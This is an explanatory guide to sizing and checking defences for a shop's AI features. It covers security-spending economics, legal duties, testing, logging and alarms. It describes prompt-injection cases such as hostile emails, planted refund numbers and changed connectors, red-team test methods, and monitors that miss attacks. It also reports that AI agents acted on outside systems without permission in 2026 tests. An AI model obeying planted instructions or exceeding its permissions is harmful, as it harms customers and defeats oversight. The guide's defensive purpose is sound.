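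A company that answers eight emails a day might reasonably rely on employees to approve each one instead. This shop sends 150, and its employees will probably stop reading carefully, so it restricts the assistant and saves approval for the ten unusual emails. The safest design here also takes less work than careful approval. That won't always be true, but a team that assumes a safer design takes more work may never compare the two.

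An attacker could still mislead an employee through a false summary. The possible harm depends on what the employee can do alone, so the shop also requires a phone call to a known number before anyone changes a supplier's bank details. If the mail software couldn't enforce the restrictions, the shop would have to give up automatic replies or the assistant itself.

### Is there a general limit on spending?

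Economists' best-known general answer to how much security is worth buying comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In it, Gordon and Loeb show that, under certain assumptions, a company should never spend more on security than about 37% of its expected loss.

Their model describes a company protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. The company would lose λ in a breach. The probability that somebody attempts one is t, and the probability that an attempt succeeds without extra security is v. Gordon and Loeb write L for tλ, so the expected loss without extra security is vL. If the company spends z, the probability of success falls from v to S(z, v), and the net benefit is

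[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The company should keep spending until the next pound reduces the expected loss by only a pound. Gordon and Loeb assume diminishing returns, so each pound helps less than the one before it. They then try two families of formulas for S:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β

S = v^(αz + 1)

The parameters α > 0 and β ≥ 1 describe how productive the spending is. For every formula in both families, the best amount to spend is less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss.

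For example, under the first formula with β = 1, α = 0.00001, v = 1 and L = $400,000, spending $100,000 halves the probability of a breach, which reduces the expected loss by $200,000. The next $100,000 would reduce the probability only from a half to a third, which reduces the expected loss by about $67,000. The best amount to spend is $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss without any spending.

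Gordon and Loeb also found that a company shouldn't always spend the most on its most vulnerable information. In the second family, with the same α and L, it should spend nothing if v is below about 10% or above about 70%. Extra spending does little for information that is already well protected, and very exposed information costs too much to protect. They conclude that a company should look at how much a defence reduces the expected loss, not at how vulnerable the information is. This is sensible for modest losses. But if the staff assistant's mailbox were too expensive to protect, that would be a reason to remove the assistant's access to it rather than leave it exposed.

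The 37% figure depends on the assumptions that the company cares only about its average loss, faces a single threat and can't suffer a catastrophe. Two further assumptions are that there are no fixed costs, so even a very small amount of spending helps, and that spending makes a breach less likely but no less harmful. The last assumption fits a filter but not the returns bot's daily limit, which reduces the loss per episode but not the number of episodes. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the model to defences that affect both the likelihood of a breach and the harm it does.

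Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% held for every formula that met their conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't. His counterexample is

S = v(1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and 0 from then on

where b is the price of complete protection. As k falls towards 2, the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss. With a small adjustment, the formula meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions. If k may fall towards 1, which breaks only a technical condition about how smooth the curve is, the best amount approaches 100%.

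The reason is easiest to see when k is close to 1, because each pound spent then removes almost the same amount of risk until none is left. Suppose £11,000 would remove the shop's whole £12,000 expected loss, and half that money would remove half the loss. Each pound would save about £1.09, so the shop should spend all £11,000, or 92% of the expected loss.

Modelling the attacker more realistically can also raise the recommended spending. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) assumes that the attacker also acts rationally, and finds that Gordon and Loeb's model sets spending too low over broad ranges of initial vulnerability. Under the 2022 model, the defender's best choice may be to spend as much as the entire potential loss. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) replaces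 Gordon and Loeb's fixed threat with attacks that come in clusters, as refund tricks shared on a forum might.

The 37% is therefore a rule of thumb at best. Willemson points out that we have no reason to think either of the original families describes a real defence. A team might still use the figure as a reason to recheck a proposal to spend £6,000 against an expected loss of £12,000. It shouldn't be a budget, because a useless filter wastes money even if it costs only 10% of the expected loss.

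### Rare disasters

An average can make very different threats look the same. Suppose one threat costs the shop £6,000 every two years, and another would cost it £3 million once in 1,000 years. Both have an expected annual loss of £3,000, but only the £3 million loss would close the shop.

Gordon and Loeb recognised this problem and excluded catastrophic losses from their model. They write that when a loss is that large, people would rather pay the average cost for certain than risk the full loss. They add that the more a company dislikes risk, the more it should spend on security.

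The ceiling guards against disasters, but it is crude. A design that could lose £49,000 passes and one that could lose £51,000 fails, although nobody can estimate a loss that precisely. The shop could make the cutoff less abrupt by applying HSE's idea that cost should count for less as the risk grows. For a worst case above £25,000, it might accept a defence that costs up to twice the expected loss it removes.

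Several features can also exceed the ceiling together. If ten features use the same model and each could lose £20,000, one attack that works on all of them could cost £200,000. Gordon and Loeb note that their model leaves out correlated risks. A team should therefore apply the ceiling to everything a single attack could reach, even if different managers own the features.

### Invented numbers

The team largely guessed the £5 cost of a delayed refund and the £3 cost of a wrong refusal, and multiplying guesses can produce figures that look more reliable than they are. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities their model needs.

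But the shop still has to decide, and a manager who rejects the filter because it feels excessive is also guessing. His colleagues can't tell which guess they disagree with. If the £3 estimate is in a spreadsheet, a head of customer service who thinks it should be £1 can change it and see that the decision stays the same, because the filter would still cost £2,000 to save £1,500.

A break-even point is most useful when it is far from the team's guess. If the limit had broken even at one episode in three years, the calculation couldn't have settled the choice. In a case like that, the team should say so and either collect better figures for a few months or try whichever option is easier to reverse. It should also round its results and note where each number came from, such as "refund report" or "guess".

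Dishonest numbers are a harder problem than uncertain ones, because a team that wants to launch can lower the frequency estimate until every defence fails the cost test. It helps if someone who doesn't own the feature sets the estimate, and if the ceiling isn't moved to suit a particular project.

### Whose losses count

A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on protecting other people. According to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), which covers cyberattacks in general, companies may rationally invest less in security than would be best for society because attacks also harm people outside the company.

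The £60,000 for the staff assistant leaves out the harm a theft would do to the 30,000 customers. If customers lost an average of £5 each through fraud and wasted time, that would add £150,000, which would not appear in the shop's accounts unless a court or regulator made the shop pay. Farrow and Szanton examined legal cases to estimate how large such outside losses are and how far the legal system makes companies bear them.

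The simplest remedy is to count every loss, whoever suffers it, because a company that ignores losses from stolen data may use too few filters. It should also count every burden its defences impose, whoever bears it. Customers bear much of the inconvenience of a delayed refund or a wrong refusal, and a company that ignores this may use too many filters.

A defence can also move risk onto other people. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* advises offsetting any such added risk against the measure's benefits. If the shop asked customers to email a copy of their passport to deter false claims, it might lose less to thieves, but anyone who broke into the mailbox could steal thousands of passport copies.

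An owner may accept all this and still not want to spend £2,000 to save his customers £5,000, and the shop's own rule can't force him to.

### The law as a minimum

Some legal duties apply regardless of the shop's calculations. Article 32 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". The GDPR has applied in the EU since May 2018, and the UK has kept its own version. The duty covers the company that decides how to use personal data and any supplier that processes the data for it.

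Article 32 allows a company to consider the state of the art and the costs of implementation. The company must also consider the nature and purpose of the processing, and how likely and severe the risks are "for the rights and freedoms of natural persons". The shop's estimate should therefore cover the risk to people, including the customers' £150,000, and not just the risk to its own profits.

The article gives no figure for how much security is enough. It lists measures to be used where appropriate, such as encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident and regular security testing. The duty clearly applies to the staff assistant. A written estimate could help the shop explain its choice to a regulator, but a favourable calculation wouldn't excuse inadequate security.

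The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out a narrower security provision in the EU's AI Act. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, and the measures that protect them must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, these include measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but an injection is an outsider's attempt to alter what a system does.

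These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
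|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The original date for most of these duties was 2 August 2026, so older compliance checklists may be wrong.

The shop's three features probably don't count as high-risk, since answering product questions, paying small refunds and drafting email aren't among those fields. If the shop started using a model to sort job applications, it would need to check whether Article 15 applied. The GDPR would apply to the applicants' data from the first day, even before December 2027.

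## Checking that the limit on harm still holds

The shop chose its defences using a map of each feature, an estimate of the loss and a guess at how often attacks would succeed. All of these describe the features on one day. If somebody gives the returns bot a new tool in March, the worst case of £6,000 estimated in January may be wrong, and nothing in the spreadsheet will show it.

A yearly review could miss such a change for months. It is better to decide in advance which changes call for a new estimate and how the team would notice them.

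| What changes | Sign that it has happened | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or data source | The feature's account has a permission that isn't on the map | The map, then the worst-case loss |
| A connector that gains a write action | Its list of actions no longer matches the saved copy | The map and the tests of each limit |
| A more capable model behind the same interface | The supplier announces a new version, or the model's name changes in the logs | Attack success rates, and every limit that assumes the model can't do something |
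| Wider use | Orders, users or refunds go beyond the range in the estimate | The worst-case loss and the cost of each defence |
| A method that spreads | Several customers send nearly the same message, or a forum describes the trick | The number of attempts and the days until stopped |
| Bounded features that start to share data | One feature writes to something another reads | A joint map, with the ceiling applied to both features together |

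Wider use doesn't always raise the loss from theft. If the shop doubles its orders, the £2,000 daily limit still caps theft at £6,000 over three days. But honest customers will reach the limit more often, so the delays will cost more than the estimated £750 a year.

Letting features share data is the easiest change to miss, because each feature can pass its own review. Suppose the product bot saves questions it couldn't answer, and a developer lets the staff assistant read them as background for its replies. An anonymous visitor could then plant a false phone number for refunds in a question, and the assistant might pass it on to hundreds of customers, even though it still replies only to the address on record.

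### Connectors that change after approval

A connector is a program that links a model to an outside service, such as a calendar or a file store. Whoever runs it can change it after a customer has approved it. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often connectors in the public MCP registry change. Of 8,900 connectors with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so while keeping the same identifiers. 370 of them had kept their name but moved the address that receives the model's requests to a different host.

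Many of these changes are probably harmless. Kraishan counts a rewritten description as a change, and a new host may only mean a new hosting company. But the registry doesn't record what a connector's tools do, so customers can't use it to tell a harmless update from a dangerous one.

The shop can save a copy of each connector's list of tools and have its software block the connector when the list changes. That isn't enough, because the same request can have a different effect in another version of the connector. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports that if a request to create a code repository doesn't say whether it should be private, version 1.4 of GitHub's connector makes it private and version 1.3 makes it public. A company that went back to the older version to escape a bug could start publishing its code. Stating "private" in every request avoided the problem in both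 versions.

Some suppliers let customers decide in advance what happens to new actions. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes three settings for some of the apps that ChatGPT can use: enable all new actions, enable only those that read, or disable them all. The last is the safest default for a shop, though it leaves existing actions switched on. Defaults also differ between plans. Actions for Google's documents and spreadsheets are off by default on the Enterprise plan, which is for large organisations, but on by default on the Business plan, so a small company may have them without choosing to.

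Permissions can also change by accident. OpenAI once reported a fault that switched off write actions for some connectors. That error was on the safe side, but administrators could switch the actions back on by hand, and someone in a hurry may switch on more actions than were enabled before.

### Enforced and assumed limits

The map shows which limits ordinary code enforces, such as the £40 maximum refund. A limit that depends on the prompt, or on the belief that the model wouldn't know how to exceed it, is only an assumption, so the worst-case estimate shouldn't rely on it.

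Assumptions about what a model can't do are especially tempting because they are often true at first. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and counted how often each agent tried to follow a planted instruction and how often it succeeded. One agent tried in 92.5% of cases, and every agent tried more often than it succeeded, often because it wasn't capable enough to finish the task.

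A team can't rely for long on an agent being too clumsy to complete an attack. When Liao and colleagues later tested newer models on whole tasks, attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% against Opus 4.6. The earlier tests had started the agents at the planted text, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the later results show that an agent can be capable enough to complete these attacks, and the lower rate for Opus 4.6 shows that a newer model can also resist them better. A team therefore can't tell in advance whether an upgrade will make attacks more or less likely to succeed.

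*The Agent in the Middle* (2026) found something similar when it passed attacks on web software through three coding agents. The agents stopped few attacks, and they did so by making mistakes in carrying them out, not by recognising and rejecting them. The same kinds of mistake spoiled ordinary tasks, so a supplier that fixes them to please its customers will let more attacks through.

OpenAI (2026), Anthropic (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026) and the UK government's AI Security Institute, or AISI (*Incident Report*, 2026), disclosed that AI agents acted on outside systems without permission during security tests in 2026. AISI says it had accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. Anthropic says it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment, which it now asks testers to verify before every evaluation.

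A limit enforced in code can still fail if an attacker can change the data it relies on. The staff assistant replies only to the address in the shop's customer records, and the mail software enforces this. But if the website lets anyone with an order number change that address, an attacker can replace it with their own, write in the customer's name and receive the reply. The team therefore has to check who can edit the data each control relies on.

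### Trying to exceed each limit

The first test leaves the model out. A developer logs in with the feature's own credentials, on a test copy of the shop's systems, and calls the tools directly. For the returns bot, she might ask for:

- a refund of £40.01, and one of £400;
- two refunds on the same order;
- a fifty-first refund of £40 within 24 hours, from a new conversation;
- two refunds at the same instant, when £1,960 of the £2,000 has gone.

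The last request tests for a common programming error. If the software checks the total for both requests before it records either payment, it calculates that £40 is left each time and approves both. An attacker with a script could use this to take far more than £2,000.

To test the staff assistant, she tries to search another customer's messages, send a message to an address that isn't on record, and add a second recipient in the copy field. She should also make a permitted request each time, because a control that blocks everything would also pass the other three tests. For content restrictions in ChatGPT, OpenAI likewise suggests testing one permitted item and one restricted item after every change.

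The second test puts a model back but assumes that the attacker already controls it. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) does this for a browser agent by telling the model to follow any planted instruction, even when it conflicts with the user's task, because a defence that depends on the model resisting such instructions "inherits the model's failure rate". For the shop, this tests the whole feature, including the software that passes requests from the model to the tools, without anyone having to write a clever attack.

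The team uses hostile text on the ordinary model only after that. It should put the text where an attacker would, such as halfway down a long complaint about a sofa or in an attached invoice. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a useful guide to scoring the results. It tested web agents on nine simulated websites and judged success by what had changed on the website, not by what the agent reported. It also confirmed before each run that the harmful change wasn't already there. For attacks planted in web pages, it recorded separately whether the agent fell for the attack and whether the attack reached its goal.

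They counted an attack as successful only if its effect was still in place when the agent finished. That makes sense for an altered setting, which the agent can change back. The shop should count an email as a completed attack as soon as it is sent, because deleting it from the sent folder doesn't recall it.

Suppose the shop sends the staff assistant 200 hostile emails before and after its supplier changes the model:

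| Result | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| The model tried to do what the email asked | 6 | 48 |
| The mail software blocked the attempt | 6 | 45 |
| The attempt failed through the model's own mistake | 0 | 3 |
| The attempt succeeded | 0 | 0 |

The new model obeys attackers eight times as often, so the shop now depends much more on the mail software. A team that recorded only successful attacks would miss this change. The three mistakes are the most urgent finding because no control stopped those attempts. The same attacks would succeed with a slightly better model or on a second try.

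These tests check only the limits the team thought of, so somebody from outside the team should also challenge the worst case itself. This person gets the map and the figure of £6,000, and tries to describe a way to lose more. For each suggestion, the team has to either name the control that stops it and show a test result, or raise the figure. Somebody from finance may do this better than another developer, because they know, for instance, that the bank charges the shop for every refund.

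### Logs and alarms

When something goes wrong, the shop will need to know what the feature did. OpenAI recommends recording at least who started the task, which agent did it, the tool and destination it used, any approval or refusal, and what changed. David C adds that a company may need the model's full input and output. For a refund, the record would include the customer's account and complaint, the amount the bot requested, and the amount the payment software paid.

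A full log of the staff assistant's activity is also a second copy of the mailbox. OpenAI advises keeping sensitive content in logs to a minimum. The shop could keep the full text for a month and only the actions after that, and store both where the assistant can't read or edit them.

Alarms should go off below the limit. Suppose honest refunds come to about £1,000 on an ordinary day. If the only alarm is at £2,000, thieves can take nearly £1,000 a day without setting it off, compared with about £200 if there is an alarm at £1,200. During a wave of 200 claims, the £1,200 alarm would go off within four hours, at least two hours before the thieves alone could use up the limit. It will also go off on busy days when nothing is wrong, so the message should show the latest claims, which an employee can check in a few minutes.

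Even a good monitor can miss attacks. *AgentSpy* (2026) tested a monitor on a coding agent that read instructions containing an attack. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs, and the monitor detected 14 of them (78%) and raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs. A shop with a monitor this good would still miss about one attack in five, though this estimate is rough because the runs covered only five tasks.

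### Stopping the feature

OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its credentials are separate steps. Stopping the agent may leave a password or access token that still works elsewhere, and revoking the credential doesn't halt a task that is already running. In an emergency, the shop should therefore:

1. stop the staff assistant and clear any emails waiting to go out;
2. revoke its access to the mailbox and the customer records;
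3. try the old credentials, to confirm that they no longer work;
4. find out what left the company, and whether another feature has the same weakness.

OpenAI advises removing the narrowest capability that carries the risk. If the problem is in sending, for example, the assistant may still be able to write drafts. Staff will ask for the feature back within the hour, so the plan should also specify who may switch it on again and what they must check first.

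The shop should practise this before an attack, and OpenAI suggests including an attempted transfer of sensitive data in the drill. The drill also tests one of the weakest guesses in the estimate, that three days would pass before anybody stopped a wave of false claims. If the team sets off the alarm on a Saturday and nobody responds until Tuesday, the guess was about right. If the only employee who can revoke the credentials is on holiday for a fortnight, the team should either raise the estimate or authorise a second employee to revoke them.

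OpenAI advises rating incidents by their completed effect and by the harm still possible, meaning what changed, what remains active and whether other deployments are exposed. By this standard, 500 blocked attempts to email a stranger are less serious than one email that went out with a customer's address in it. The blocked attempts still deserve attention because they show that somebody is trying, and 500 is more than the 150 or so attempts the shop had guessed for a whole year.

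### What a quiet period can prove

After a year without an incident, someone will suggest that the defences are stronger than the shop needs. The *rule of three* is a simple way to check how much a clean record proves. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is more than 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no complications from keyhole operations.

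It follows from asking how high the true probability p could be before n trials without an event became surprising, meaning that they would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Hostile emails, none successful | Upper limit per attempt | Chance that 100 attempts include a success, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
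| 50 | 6% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Only attacks count as trials. If only 12 of the 37,500 emails the staff assistant handled in a year were hostile, the sample size is 12. That is too small for the shortcut, and the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 22%.

The result is a ceiling and shouldn't go into the expected annual loss as the likely rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommend combining the trials with whatever else is known. After 300 failed attacks, the ceiling is 1%. Starting from the assumption that every possible rate is equally likely gives an estimate of about 0.33%, while another standard assumption meant to reflect no prior knowledge gives 0.17%. With so little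 data, the starting assumption alone can double the estimate, so the shop does better to start from published rates for its model.

The rule has a deeper problem with attackers because it assumes that every trial, including future ones, has the same chance of success. This is reasonable for the assistant's own mistakes. If it has never sent a reply to the wrong customer in 37,500 emails, the true rate is probably below three a year. But an attacker changes his method when it fails. In Huang and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 15.2% of the time when the attacker didn't learn from earlier results and 20.4% when it did, with the same number of tries on the same tasks. Even a very precise measurement of the first rate would have underestimated the second.

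The team can make the same error in its own tests. If it sends ten hostile emails 30 times each, it has something closer to ten independent trials than 300. Earlier trials no longer count once the supplier replaces the model.

### When to loosen a defence

Some requests to loosen a defence don't depend on the record. For example, a manager might want the staff assistant to search the whole mailbox again. The mailbox is as valuable to a thief after a quiet year as it was before, so this would bring the worst realistic harm back to at least £60,000, which is above the shop's ceiling.

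Where the worst case stays below the ceiling, the shop can use a defence's break-even frequency to work out how long it must go without an incident before it can justify removing that defence. By the rule of three, which also applies to time, the rate is probably below 3/t a year after t years without an event. The £2,000 daily limit pays for itself if a refund trick spreads more than once in 24 years, so the shop would need 72 years without one spreading to rule out that rate. The refund filter was worth having only if tricks spread more than twice a year, so if the shop had bought it anyway, 18 months without one spreading would be a fair argument for removing it.

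But that would be fair only if the filter weren't the reason for the quiet. The shop can check by running the filter for a while with blocking turned off, as in the trial for false positives. The daily limit caps the loss during this test.

A change in the facts is better evidence for loosening. For example, the shop may have added a second enforced limit that covers the same harm, or learned that a defence costs much more than expected. OpenAI's condition for giving an agent more freedom is that the security team understands exactly what authority it is adding, and that monitoring and recovery are still adequate.

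The shop can often loosen a limit for part of the time. Raising the daily limit to £3,200 all year would clear the 30 or so refunds that wait on each of the five busiest days, saving £750 a year. But it would also let thieves take another £3,600 over three days, which averages £1,800 a year at one wave every two years. Raising the limit only on the five busy days saves the same £750 and, if waves come at random, adds about £25 a year to the expected loss. Thieves may prefer the busy days, but the change still saves money overall unless more than about two waves in five arrive then. The payment software should lower the limit again on a set date, because staff are likely to forget by January.
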